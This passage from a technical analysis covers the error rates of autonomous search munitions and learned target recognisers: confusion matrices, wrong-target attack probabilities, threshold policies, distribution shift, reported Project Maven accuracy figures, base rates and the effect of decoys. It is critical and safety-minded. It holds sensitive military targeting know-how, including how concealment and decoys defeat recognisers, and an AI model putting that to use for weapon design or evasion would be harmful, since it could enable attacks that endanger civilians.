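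### The confusion matrix

In the 2000s, researchers at the U.S. Air Force Institute of Technology studied wide area search munitions, small flying weapons that search the ground and attack the first object they classify as a target. Each munition has one warhead and destroys itself in the attack, so attacking the wrong object also ends its search. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) traces the work to a 1998 paper by David Jacques and Robert Leblanc, who argued that single-shot Pk figures do not apply to a weapon that has to search tens of square kilometres for its target.

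The basic tool is the confusion matrix, which gives, for each true kind of object, how often the recogniser reports each possible kind. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, starts with the smallest version, which has only targets and non-targets. With notional numbers, it might look like this:

| | The object is a target | The object is not a target |
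|---|---|---|
| Recogniser reports a target | 90% | 5% |
| Recogniser reports no target | 10% | 95% |

Each column adds up to 100 per cent because the recogniser must report something about every object it meets. The 90 per cent is the probability of target report, or target report rate. The 5 per cent is the false report rate, and for this weapon every false report leads to a wrong-target attack. (Some papers in this series use "probability of false target report" for the 95 per cent, the chance of correctly reporting a false target, so a reader who compares them needs to check which figure is meant.)

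A commander would most like to know what share of reported targets are real. A matrix like this cannot give that share on its own, because the share also depends on the mix of objects on the ground. Suppose the recogniser could examine every object without attacking any. With five non-targets for every target, 22 per cent of its target reports would be false. With the same matrix but 100 non-targets for every target, 85 per cent would be false.

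### One munition and one target

An analyst needs a model of the search to calculate the chance of a wrong-target attack from the matrix. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derive this chance for a munition that sweeps once over an area A containing one target, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the area. The area also contains false targets, which are objects the recogniser could mistake for valid targets.

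They assume that the false targets follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that they lie at random, independently of one another, at a known average density. If a patch of ground contains k false targets on average, the chance that it contains none is then e^(−k).

Let d be the density of false targets, f the false report rate and p the target report rate. The munition misreports only a fraction f of the false targets, so over the whole area it would make on average

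m = d × f × A

false reports if it never attacked anything. By the time it has swept a fraction s of the area, the average is ms, and the chance that it has made none, and so still exists, is e^(−ms).

It attacks the target at that moment if the target lies in the next thin strip of ground, which has probability ds, and if it reports the target correctly, which has probability p. The chance of all this is p e^(−ms) ds. Adding up the strips from the start of the sweep to the end gives

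P(attacks the target) = p × (1 − e^(−m)) / m

The munition finishes its sweep without attacking anything if it makes no false report in the whole area and also fails to report the target:

P(attacks nothing) = (1 − p) × e^(−m)

Whatever probability is left is the chance of a wrong-target attack.

Suppose the area is 50 square kilometres and contains five false targets on average (0.1 per square kilometre), and that the recogniser reports 90 per cent of targets. The table compares two false report rates.

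| | False report rate 5% | False report rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average false reports in a full sweep (m) | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Munition attacks the target | 79.6% | 46.6% |
| Munition attacks a wrong object | 12.6% | 51.2% |
| Munition attacks nothing | 7.8% | 2.2% |

When this weapon's false report rate rises from 5 to 30 per cent, it attacks the wrong object in one of every two launches instead of one in eight. It is also less likely to attack the real target, even though it recognises targets as well as before, because it often destroys itself on something else first.

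That second effect lowers Pk, but Pk does not show why it fell. If an attack on the target kills it 80 per cent of the time, Pk counted from launch falls from 0.64 to 0.37. A planner who saw only this fall might suspect a weak warhead or poor guidance and assign more munitions, each with a 51 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target.

The calculation assumes that the target is there. If the intelligence is out of date and the area contains only false targets, the chance of a wrong-target attack is 1 − e^(−m), or 22 per cent at the lower false report rate and 78 per cent at the higher. No valid target can end the search early, so the munition keeps searching until it mistakes something for a target or has covered the whole area.

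### The same recogniser in different places

The density of false targets and the false report rate enter the formula only as a product. If the density is 0.1 per square kilometre and the false report rate is 5 per cent, raising the density to 0.6 gives the same 51 per cent chance of a wrong-target attack as raising the false report rate to 30 per cent. Jacques calls the product the false target attack rate and reports that earlier analyses found it to be the most critical factor in the success of these munitions. In his own example of a 50-square-kilometre search, success drops quickly once this rate exceeds about 0.01 per square kilometre.

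Nobody can therefore state this rate for a weapon alone. Jacques contrasts a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert with a search for a command van near a highway intersection, where far more objects look like the target. Two test teams could measure the same recogniser perfectly and still report very different attack rates because they tested in different places.

A larger confusion matrix helps because the objects that fool a recogniser are not all alike. Jacques extends the matrix to several kinds of target and non-target. This one is again notional, and both tanks and rocket launchers are valid targets:

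| Recogniser reports | Tank | Rocket launcher | Tractor | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 80% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| Rocket launcher | 10% | 84% | 2% | 4% |
| Not a target | 10% | 10% | 90% | 95% |

When the recogniser reports a tank as a rocket launcher, Jacques does not count this as a wrong-target attack, because the munition was allowed to attack either. The tank's target report rate is therefore 80 plus 10, or 90 per cent. The false report rate is 10 per cent for tractors and 5 per cent for buses. To find the false target attack rate, an analyst multiplies each false report rate by the density of that kind of object and adds the results.

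Suppose the munition searches 50 square kilometres of farmland for one tank, with 0.08 tractors and 0.02 buses per square kilometre. The attack rate is 0.009 per square kilometre, and the chance of a wrong-target attack is 21 per cent. Nearly all of that chance comes from tractors, and the chance of attacking a bus is about 2 per cent. If the search moves to a suburb with 0.01 tractors and 0.3 buses per square kilometre, the chance of a wrong-target attack rises to 34 per cent and the chance of attacking a bus to 31 per cent.

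The recogniser has not changed. Its false report rate, averaged over the objects it observes, is lower in the suburb, at about 5 per cent compared with 9 per cent on the farmland, because it misidentifies buses less often than tractors. But there are many more buses in the suburb than tractors on the farmland.

### Trading target attacks against wrong-target attacks

If operators lower the score threshold for attacking, the weapon attacks more real targets but also more objects that aren't targets. The receiver operating characteristic curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the share of real targets attacked against the share of other objects attacked at each threshold.

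Kish and colleagues use the formula f = p / (c − (c − 1)p) for this curve, where c is the quality of the sensor and software. Their example has c = 100 and an average of 25 false targets in the area. The table comes from putting various target report rates into their formulas, and its middle rows are close to solutions they give.

| Target report rate | False report rate | Attacks the target | Attacks a wrong object | Attacks nothing |
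|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4% | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| 56% | 1.3% | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| 72% | 2.5% | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| 100% | 100% | 4% | 96% | 0% |

With a fixed threshold, this munition attacks the target at most about 53 per cent of the time, and at that setting it attacks a wrong object 32 per cent of the time. A recogniser that reports 90 per cent of targets makes the weapon attack the target less often, and wrong objects more often, than one that reports 72 per cent. A developer who tuned the recogniser to catch as many targets as possible, without modelling the search, could easily choose the 90 per cent setting.

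If a commander will accept at most a 20 per cent chance of a wrong-target attack, the chance of a target attack falls by only five percentage points, from 53 to 48 per cent, a trade-off that Pk alone can't show.

The system operating characteristic is a curve showing the best achievable chance of attacking a target for each permitted chance of attacking a wrong target. Kish (2005) uses this name in *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, and Rosario calls it the weapon operating characteristic. The curve describes a whole mission, so it depends on the size of the area and the number of false targets, whereas the receiver operating characteristic describes how the recogniser handles one object.

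Kish illustrates the curve with an invented commander who wants a better than 50 per cent chance of attacking a target and a less than 30 per cent chance of attacking any false target. His analysts draw the curve for vehicles with one, two, three and five warheads, and find that none can meet both demands. The commander must relax a requirement or look for another weapon. The analysts also adjust the vehicle's speed so that it always covers five square kilometres per minute, because the available sensor data describe only that rate. The recogniser's error rates might be different at another rate, in which case the curve would no longer apply.

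### Thresholds that change during the flight

The threshold need not stay fixed. Little is lost if a single-use munition attacks a doubtful object near the end of its search, because it will otherwise be wasted. Kish and colleagues find that, with no limit on wrong-target attacks, the best policy is to lower the threshold steadily and stop discriminating shortly before the end. They call this "go for broke". It improves the chance of a target attack by at most 3.4 per cent in the example with 25 false targets, and the best threshold varies less over the search as the limit on wrong-target attacks tightens.

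This is a poor trade-off where civilians are present. It also means a munition with a frozen recogniser could have a false report rate that rises from minute to minute by design. A tester who pooled results from whole flights would get an average too high for the early part of the search and too low for the end.

Changing the threshold during the search matters much more when the target's approximate position is known. In another example from Kish and colleagues, the munition searches outward in rings from the target's estimated position, and false targets lie at the same density everywhere. With a fixed threshold and no limit on wrong-target attacks, it attacks the target 61.5 per cent of the time and a false target 38.5 per cent. Limiting wrong-target attacks to 20 per cent cuts target attacks to 5.7 per cent, because the munition keeps searching out to ten times the standard deviation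 of the target's position, where almost only false targets remain. A threshold that rises until the munition in effect stops attacking does far better, as would ending the search sooner.

Another way to reduce wrong-target attacks is to require a second munition to confirm each target. Jacques simulated this with a target report rate and a kill probability of 0.8 each. At a false target attack rate of 0.05 per square kilometre, confirmation raised mission success from 20 to 49 per cent. At 0.005 it lowered success from 72 to 70 per cent, because both munitions had to recognise the real target. Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, found a similar pattern in simulations with several targets. Confirmation led to fewer targets killed when the rate was below about 0.005, and more as the rate rose. Jacques treats the two munitions'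 decisions as independent, an assumption that favours confirmation if both run the same recogniser.

### What the calculation takes as known

These measures count the right event, and a commander can set a limit on it. But their results depend on their inputs, and the two most important inputs, the confusion matrix and the density of false targets, are hard to know. Kish assumes that the distributions of targets and false targets are correct.

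Rosario says planners can estimate the number of false targets from readily available intelligence, but he advises overestimating it when in doubt. If the true number is lower, the chance of a wrong-target attack stays below the limit, though the weapon will attack fewer real targets. An underestimate has the reverse effect. Suppose a planner expects 25 false targets and chooses the 56 per cent target report rate from the table to keep the chance of a wrong-target attack at 20 per cent. If there are actually 50, the chance is 35 per cent.

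Even a correct average may not be enough, because vehicles gather in car parks, farmyards and traffic jams rather than spreading out at random. In the earlier example of a 50-square-kilometre search, with a 30 per cent false report rate and an average of five false targets, the standard calculation gives every area a 51 per cent chance of a wrong-target attack. If half of all such areas have no false targets and the other half average ten, the chance is zero in the empty areas and 71 per cent in the crowded ones.

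Tests of the formulas so far provide little evidence about these inputs. Jacques compared his predictions with a simulation of two munitions in eight cases and found that they agreed to within about 6 per cent. Since the simulation also drew its outcomes from a confusion matrix and scattered its false targets at random, the agreement shows mainly that the algebra is right. Rosario describes a companion experiment with a remote-controlled car whose camera responded to a particular colour. The experimenters laid out coloured shapes of different sizes as true and false targets and measured how often the camera confused them. The errors came from a real sensor, but the experimenters had chosen everything that could confuse it.

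The probability of a wrong-target attack also does not measure how serious the mistake is. Kish raises the prospect of an autonomous vehicle destroying a school bus full of children, but his definition of false targets covers non-combatants, decoys and objects of little military value. An attack on an inflatable decoy, which wastes a munition, therefore counts the same as an attack on a bus, which may be a catastrophe. The larger matrix that Jacques proposes can separate them, and he suggests using it to estimate harm to civilian vehicles, but it needs much more data. As with the fuze in the earlier example, a team would need 299 error-free encounters with buses to show that a recogniser misreports fewer than one in a hundred, and it would have to repeat the test for ambulances, tractors and every other kind of object it wanted to list separately.

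A change in the false report rate is harder to guard against than a change in density. If the rate doubles from 1.3 to 2.5 per cent while the number of false targets stays at 25, the planner's 20 per cent becomes 35, as it did when the number of false targets doubled. An analyst can count vehicles in recent aerial photographs and add a margin, but cannot tell from the photographs how often a learned recogniser will misreport those vehicles. The rate measured in testing may not hold once the scene, the enemy's behaviour or the software changes.

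## Why a learned recogniser's error rates change between test and use

A recogniser's overall error rate is an average over the conditions in which it works. If a share w₁ of the objects are in the first condition and the recogniser gets a share e₁ of those wrong, and so on for the other conditions, then

overall error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

Testers choose each condition's share of the test when they set up a range, and they measure the error rate in each condition. In the earlier example of an enemy who hides vehicles under netting, only the shares changed. Weapons in the field can also meet a condition that the testers left out, where nobody has measured the error rate, and a new software version can change every error rate at once. An engineer can correct a wrong wind entry in an error budget and recalculate, but no comparable formula gives a recogniser's error rate in snow from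 its error rate on sand. Someone has to collect images of vehicles in snow and count the mistakes.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians sort distribution shifts by which part of the data has changed. Let x be an image and y the true kind of object in it. The test data follow some joint distribution of x and y, which can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(y | x) is the chance that the object is of kind y, given the image, and p(x | y) is the chance of getting that image from an object of kind y. Each standard name refers to a change in one of these factors.

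| Name | What changes | Example | What still holds from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the images | Snow covers vehicles that the model learned to recognise on sand | The correct label for each image, but not necessarily the error rate |
| Label shift | p(y), the mix of objects | The weapon moves from a tank battle to a busy road | The confusion matrix, but not the share of target reports that are correct |
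| Concept shift | The correct label for a given image | The enemy captures tanks and uses them | Only results for objects whose status is the same |

Terms for these changes vary. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a white paper that argues for regulation, uses "data drift" when the training and test data no longer match the conditions of use. Its term "model drift" also covers changes in the correct answer, for example when uniforms or legal definitions change.

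Real changes usually combine more than one of these types. An army that moves from a desert to a city in winter encounters new backgrounds and a new mix of vehicles at the same time, and it may also encounter civilians driving trucks that its recogniser learned to label as military. Distinguishing the types is still useful because they need different remedies. New images of snow help with the type of change in the first row, but photographs can't show who is driving a captured tank, however many are collected.

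### Images unlike the training images

A recogniser gives an answer for every image, including images that resemble nothing in its training data. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain why with a toy example. They fit a curve through 11 points taken from a parabola with small measurement errors. Where the points are close together, the fitted curve nearly matches the parabola. In a wide gap between two points, no data constrain the curve, and it drifts away from the parabola. A more flexible function, such as a deep neural network, could zigzag wildly in the gap and still pass through every point. The curve has a value everywhere, and the value alone does not show whether there were data nearby.

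An image recogniser has the same problem with many more inputs. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 10,000 numbers, and the training images cover very little of the space of possible images. The model may also have learned to use features that happened to correlate with the label in the training set. If most of the tanks in that set stood on sand and most of the tractors on grass, the model will probably use the colour of the ground to tell them apart.

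An ordinary accuracy test can miss differences between the training data and the conditions of use. Stadelmann and colleagues explain that developers measure accuracy on part of the original data, held back from training, and assume that new data will resemble it. Suppose a team films 20 vehicles from a helicopter on three afternoons and sets aside a random fifth of the frames for testing. Nearly every test frame will closely resemble a training frame filmed a fraction of a second earlier. A score of 98 per cent would show only that the model recognises those 20 vehicles on those three afternoons. Holding back all the frames from one afternoon, or all those of five vehicles, would probably give a lower but more useful score.

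MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles that U.S. defence researchers made in the 1990s, is still a common benchmark for radar recognition. In its standard test, a model learns ten kinds of vehicle from images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal, then classifies the same vehicles seen from 15 degrees. Neural networks have reached about 99 per cent on this test, but the test images differ very little from the training images. The vehicles stand on much the same ground in both sets, so part of a network's score can come from the background. On the collection's images from 30 and 45 degrees, models trained at 17 degrees typically do a little worse at 30 and much worse at 45, because the bright points in a radar image are reflections that shift or vanish as the angle changes.

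### A change of sensor and angle

The best-known military example involved a larger change. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior U.S. Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well at first on data from a sensor searching at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. It was then given data from another sensor searching for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its stated confidence was about 90 per cent.

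A user who trusted that confidence would have expected about ten mistakes in every 100 answers but got about 75. Simpson found this overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and he blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

The account does not show which change caused the failure, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. The change of angle alone could plausibly explain much of it. A missile on its launcher looks like a long tube above a row of wheels from the side, but from above it looks like a narrow rectangle, as does a lorry. Simpson's figures are also rounded and were given in speech, without the number of images or a definition of a correct answer. They are good evidence that a recogniser can fail badly without a matching fall in its confidence, but they cannot be used to predict how far another recogniser's accuracy would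 drop.

Simpson was describing an experimental program that had received data from a second sensor. Some later versions of the story omit this context. A 2026 article in Air Force Times says the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", which suggests combat or at least field use.

### The Maven figures and their origin

The other widely quoted numbers come from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using learned models to find objects in drone video. It now combines satellite images and other intelligence to suggest targets. People decide whether to attack, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon, but its models do the same job as a weapon's recogniser.

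In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the analysts worked with the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, that Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and that Maven's success rate dropped in other terrain. Air Force Times, citing the same report, says accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

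These figures reappeared in 2026 as if they were new. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* states that Maven's accuracy "in the Iran campaign has been assessed at approximately 60 percent", and repeats the 84 and 30 percent figures. It gives the same figures in the same order as the Air Force Times article, followed by Simpson's, and credits Defense News, whose Ukraine correspondent wrote that article. Most likely, someone rewrote the Air Force Times article and dropped the reference to 2024. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, declined to comment on how the system had performed in the Iran war.

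The rewriting also changed what the number measures. A 60 per cent success rate at naming objects became a claim that two in five targets contain errors serious enough to affect a strike, although analysts may reject a wrong identification before it becomes a target. The article presents the figures as background to a missile strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, but it reports that the cause was an outdated intelligence record of the site, which is a kind of error that a recogniser's accuracy does not measure.

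Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that models which had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, the models could not recognise tanks or tell whether a tank had lost its turret, and they failed on objects in snow. Detection scores there fell to between 10 and 30 per cent, then began to recover after the companies retrained their models on new images.

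Manson's interviews and the Bloomberg report may not be independent. She said in Tech Policy Press's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the 18th Airborne Corps gave her an unclassified demonstration before her magazine article on Maven appeared, and the 2024 figures involve the same corps. The repeated "below 30 per cent" figure could come from a single finding or a few related ones.

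Two accounts cover Maven's first year. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes a trial on video from a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, covers Maven's early use in Somalia.

| Setting | Reported result | Account |
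|---|---|---|
| Drone video, Middle East, 2017 | About 60% correct, then about 80% after updates | Government Executive |
| Drone video, Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Tests reported in 2024 | About 60% correct, analysts 84% | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
| Bad weather or poor visibility, reported in 2024 | Below 30% | Air Force Times |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
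| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |

The two figures of 60 per cent come from different tests, so they don't show that Maven made no progress in seven years. One test used video from a single small drone, the other involved a system that also used satellites, and the objects and places differed too. None of the accounts includes the number of test images or the exact criteria for a correct answer. They are more useful as evidence that a recogniser lost at least half of its accuracy when it moved to new terrain or weather.

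The analysts' 84 per cent is also not the right comparison for Maven's 30 per cent, because nobody has published the analysts' score in snow or heavy cloud. Manson said that the Maven team struggled to measure its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. People and algorithms also make different mistakes. Kraus describes a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

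### A new mix of objects

The share of target reports that are correct depends on the mix of objects on the ground, as the earlier confusion matrix showed. Suppose a recogniser reports 95 per cent of targets and 2 per cent of other objects as targets. The table shows its results for 100,000 objects in three places.

| | Half are targets | One in 50 is a target | One in 1,000 is a target |
|---|---|---|---|
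| Targets reported as targets | 47,500 | 1,900 | 95 |
| Other objects reported as targets | 1,000 | 1,960 | 1,998 |
| Share of target reports that are correct | 98% | 49% | 4.5% |
| Share of all answers that are correct | 96.5% | 97.9% | 98.0% |

The share of target reports that are correct falls from 98 to 49 per cent between the first two places, but the share of all answers that are correct rises slightly, because most objects in the second place are not targets and the recogniser identifies non-targets more accurately. A developer who reports only overall accuracy could therefore truthfully claim an improvement in the second place, even though half of the weapon's attacks there would be on the wrong object.

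A target report multiplies the odds that the object is a target by 47.5, which is the rate at which the recogniser reports targets as targets (0.95) divided by the rate at which it reports other objects as targets (0.02). If half of the objects are targets, a report raises the odds from 1:1 to 47.5:1, but if one in 50 is a target, it raises them from 1:49 to about 0.97:1.

The recogniser would need a false report rate 49 times lower, about 0.04 per cent, to be right 98 per cent of the time in the second place. By the same reasoning as for the fuze, testers would need more than 7,300 encounters with other objects, without a false report, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was that low.

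Rule-based weapons have the same weakness, as American Patriot air-defence batteries showed during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the U.S. Army expected heavy missile attacks and therefore gave the batteries considerable autonomy. In the first 30 days, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to a 2005 report by a Pentagon advisory board. On 22 March, a battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A Patriot also classified a U.S. Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

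Suppose a battery misclassified only one sortie in 1,000 as a missile. That would produce 41 false reports, so even if the battery also detected all nine missile attacks, only 18 per cent of its missile reports would be correct. The real shootdowns had other causes too. The system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not work, and the battery was waiting for communications equipment still in transit from the United States. But those safeguards were meant to catch misclassifications, and the mix of traffic produced far more misclassifications than the planners had expected.

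The mix of objects may also explain why the early accounts of Maven seem to disagree. If one object in 50 is a vehicle, a model that correctly identifies 80 per cent of vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of other objects for vehicles would be wrong in 55 per cent of its vehicle reports. Government Executive's figure seems to describe how often the model identified objects correctly, and Kraus's describes how often its detections were wrong. The accounts also concern different places, so this is only a possible explanation. Still, a reader needs to know whether a percentage is a share of the objects or of the detections.

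### An enemy who adapts

An enemy looks for the conditions in which a weapon does worst. Suppose testers try four kinds of concealment, and the weapon reports 90, 80, 60 and 10 per cent of the concealed targets, an average of 60 per cent. If the enemy discovers the fourth method and has the means to use it, it will conceal every vehicle that way, and the rate in the field will be 10 per cent. The lowest test result is therefore a better guide than the average when an enemy can choose, though it covers only the methods the testers thought of.

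An enemy may be able to find the software's weak points without seeing it, by watching which vehicles the weapons attack and which they pass over, especially if many weapons run the same model and make the same mistakes.

Ukrainian experience suggests that camouflage has a large effect. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thought it would work better in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". This is one manufacturer's impression and isn't based on a count, but a manufacturer has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own kind of product. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

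Decoys also do harm by adding to the confusion matrix a kind of object that testers may never have measured. In the place where one object in 50 is a target, 1,000 ordinary objects include 20 targets. The recogniser correctly reports 19 of them and falsely reports about 20 of the other 980 objects. If the enemy sets out 60 inflatable tanks and the recogniser reports 80 per cent of them as targets, that adds 48 false reports, and the share of target reports that are correct falls from 49 to 22 per cent. If the enemy also hides its real tanks well enough to halve the number of correct reports, from 19 to about 10, the share falls to 13 per cent.

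The old test results for tanks and ordinary vehicles in the open may still be perfectly accurate after all this.

### New software versions

In the 2017 trial, Maven's accuracy rose from about 60 to about 80 per cent in just over a week, after what Government Executive called "a handful of on-the-fly software updates". An average over that trial would therefore combine results from different versions of the software, all of which might be out of use by the time an analyst published it.

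An update that raises a recogniser's average accuracy can hide a dangerous rise in one kind of error. Suppose a test set contains 900 military vehicles and 100 buses. The old version recognises 720 of the military vehicles and wrongly reports one bus as a target, for an overall accuracy of 82 per cent. The new version recognises 810 and wrongly reports ten buses, for an overall accuracy of 90 per cent. Accuracy has risen by eight points, but the chance that the weapon reports a bus as a target has risen from 1 to 10 per cent.

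Retraining a neural network to recognise one kind of object better can change its errors on others, because it uses the same internal numbers to recognise them all. Adjusting those numbers to catch more half-hidden trucks also changes the scores for buses. Training also usually involves chance, for instance in the numbers' starting values and the order of the images, so two runs on the same data can produce models with similar average error rates but different mistakes. A developer who retrains a network therefore has to test the old cases again.

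Choosing between versions by their test scores can also overstate accuracy. If a team builds 20 versions that are all truly 70 per cent accurate, and tests each on the same 100 images, some will score higher than others by luck. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 78 per cent on average. Publishing that score would overstate the chosen version's accuracy by about eight points, even if conditions in the field match those in the test. Testing the chosen version on fresh images would remove this bias, but only if the team does not then use those images to choose the next version.

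Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn of a geographical version of this problem. In their hypothetical case, a weapon learns from images of many climates, but its developers then tune and check it only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning fits it more closely to Europe, and it may get worse in the tropics even though its original training data included them. This follows from the same mechanism as the 20 versions. A list of what was in the training data is therefore a poor guide to where a recogniser works.

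### Learning in use

A recogniser's error rates could also change if it kept learning after its release, but this is mostly a concern about future weapons. Stadelmann and colleagues say that the vast majority of deployed machine-learning systems have fixed parameters, and that they know of none that learns continually. Colijn and Podar warn at length about weapons that adapt in ways nobody anticipated, but such adaptation is a weak explanation for failures so far. The Maven models that failed in Ukraine failed because the scene had changed, and their performance recovered after people retrained them.

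If militaries field weapons that keep learning during use, the main difficulty will be getting correct labels for them to learn from. Developers label each training image, but a weapon on a mission has only its own reports and perhaps a brief view of the result. If it learns from each confident report as though it were correct, a tractor that it misclassified as an armoured vehicle becomes a training example of one, and the next tractor gets a higher score for being an armoured vehicle. Simpson's recogniser, with 90 per cent confidence and 25 per cent accuracy, would have trained mostly on wrong labels.

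### What more varied training data can repair

Many engineers would attribute these failures to a shortage of data and say that a recogniser trained on images of snow, jungle and netting would not fail on them. Much of this is true. In the clearest example, from Ukraine, the Maven team brought in satellites, collected images of the Russian tank columns on the way to Kyiv and had the models retrained, after which detection scores rose.

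Civilian research also suggests that models trained on more varied data lose less accuracy when the images change. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. It matched an older model's accuracy on a standard set of photographs and lost much less accuracy on sketches and on objects in unusual positions. A weapon's recogniser may benefit less from such data, because the internet has plenty of pictures of dogs and chairs in many styles but few of a particular missile launcher under a camouflage net.

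The public military evidence on newer recognisers is mixed. Manson told The Wire China that in 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train models on them. The models recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But she said accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", and that if a boat has only one camera, a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. Neither this effort nor the Ukrainian recovery is a controlled comparison, which would test an old and a new model on the same unfamiliar images.

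Some of the missing data are hard to get. The Defense One article notes that a carmaker can photograph pedestrians from every angle, while pictures of Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles are scarce. Militaries may have plenty of overhead images and almost none from the ground. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones. These can supply new angles and lighting, but they contain only what the developers know to include. If crews in the field weld cages onto their vehicles, the synthetic images will lack the cages until the developers learn of the change.

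Labels can also be unreliable. Maven's team first used military volunteers, who were inconsistent and sometimes wrote expletives on the images, and then a series of companies. Manson said that problems remain, and that one U.S. intelligence agency has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Wrong labels spoil tests as well as training. If 5 per cent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect recogniser will score 95 per cent, and one that has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes may score higher.

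The number of combinations also grows quickly. Six viewing angles, four kinds of weather, five backgrounds, four kinds of concealment, three sensors and ten kinds of object make 14,400 combinations. A model does not need to train on all of them. If it has learned to recognise tanks on sand and lorries in snow, it may well recognise tanks in snow. But testers still have to check that it does, and 299 error-free trials for each combination would take about 4.3 million images. Testers therefore have to choose which conditions to cover and state results separately for each.

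Better training would not remove the effect of the mix of objects. A recogniser that detected 95 per cent of targets and mistook 2 per cent of other objects for targets in every climate would still be right in 98 per cent of its target reports in one place and 49 per cent in another. Lowering the false report rate would raise the share of correct reports everywhere, but that share would still depend on what is on the ground. If a truck has passed from an army to a farmer, training on more pictures of it will not help the recogniser distinguish its new owner from its old one.

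Against an adapting enemy, the value of new data depends on how quickly it can be used. Manson said that the retraining for Ukraine took time, and that having models suited to the terrain and the enemy's equipment matters most in the opening days of a war. Suppose it takes three weeks to collect images of a new kind of camouflage, label them, retrain the model and test it. If the enemy changes its camouflage every two weeks, in line with Patt's earlier estimate of how soon countermeasures appear, each new version will reach the front a week after the camouflage it learned to recognise has gone out of use.

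## Errors shared by many weapons running the same software

Camouflage that fools one weapon will probably fool the next if both run the same version of a recogniser. Weapons sent to the same place at the same time receive very similar images, with the same netting, low sun and decoys, so they tend to make mistakes together. A planner who puts an average kill probability, p, into the formula for n independent shots, 1 − (1 − p)^n, can therefore badly overstate the chance that at least one weapon kills the target.

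### Shots with a common aiming error

Gunnery analysts studied shared errors long before anyone built a learned recogniser. Washburn uses "dispersion" for errors that vary independently from shot to shot and "bias" for any error common to all the shots, such as the wrong coordinates in the earlier four-shot example.

When there is a bias, analysts can't simply multiply together each shot's average chance of missing. They first fix the common error at some value u, multiply the chances of missing given that value, and only then average over all the values that u could take:

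P(every shot misses) = average over u of [(1 − p₁(u)) × (1 − p₂(u)) × … × (1 − pₙ(u))]

Here p₁(u) is the first shot's chance of a kill when the common error is u. Once u is fixed, the only remaining error is dispersion, so the shots are independent and their probabilities can be multiplied.

In one of Washburn's examples, a crew fires four weapons that each kill a target within 7.5 metres (the unit is arbitrary). The common error has a standard deviation of 7.5 metres in each direction, and the dispersion only 1 metre. A single shot aimed at the target kills it about 39 per cent of the time, so a formula that assumes independent errors gives four such shots an 86 per cent chance. Their actual chance is about 47 per cent, because the four land close together. Washburn finds that the crew should instead aim at the corners of a square around the target, with sides of 11.7 metres, which raises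 the chance to 80 per cent even though each shot is less likely to kill the target.

The method requires the analyst to decide which errors are common. Wind, for example, is common only if it stays constant during the firing. Recognition errors can be sorted in the same way:

| Cause of the recognition error | Weapons that share it |
|---|---|
| No snow in the training images | Every weapon with that software version, wherever there is snow |
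| Netting over the target | Every weapon sent against that target |
| Low sun or drifting smoke | Weapons that arrive within the same few minutes |
| Dirt on a lens | One weapon |

### A common recognition error

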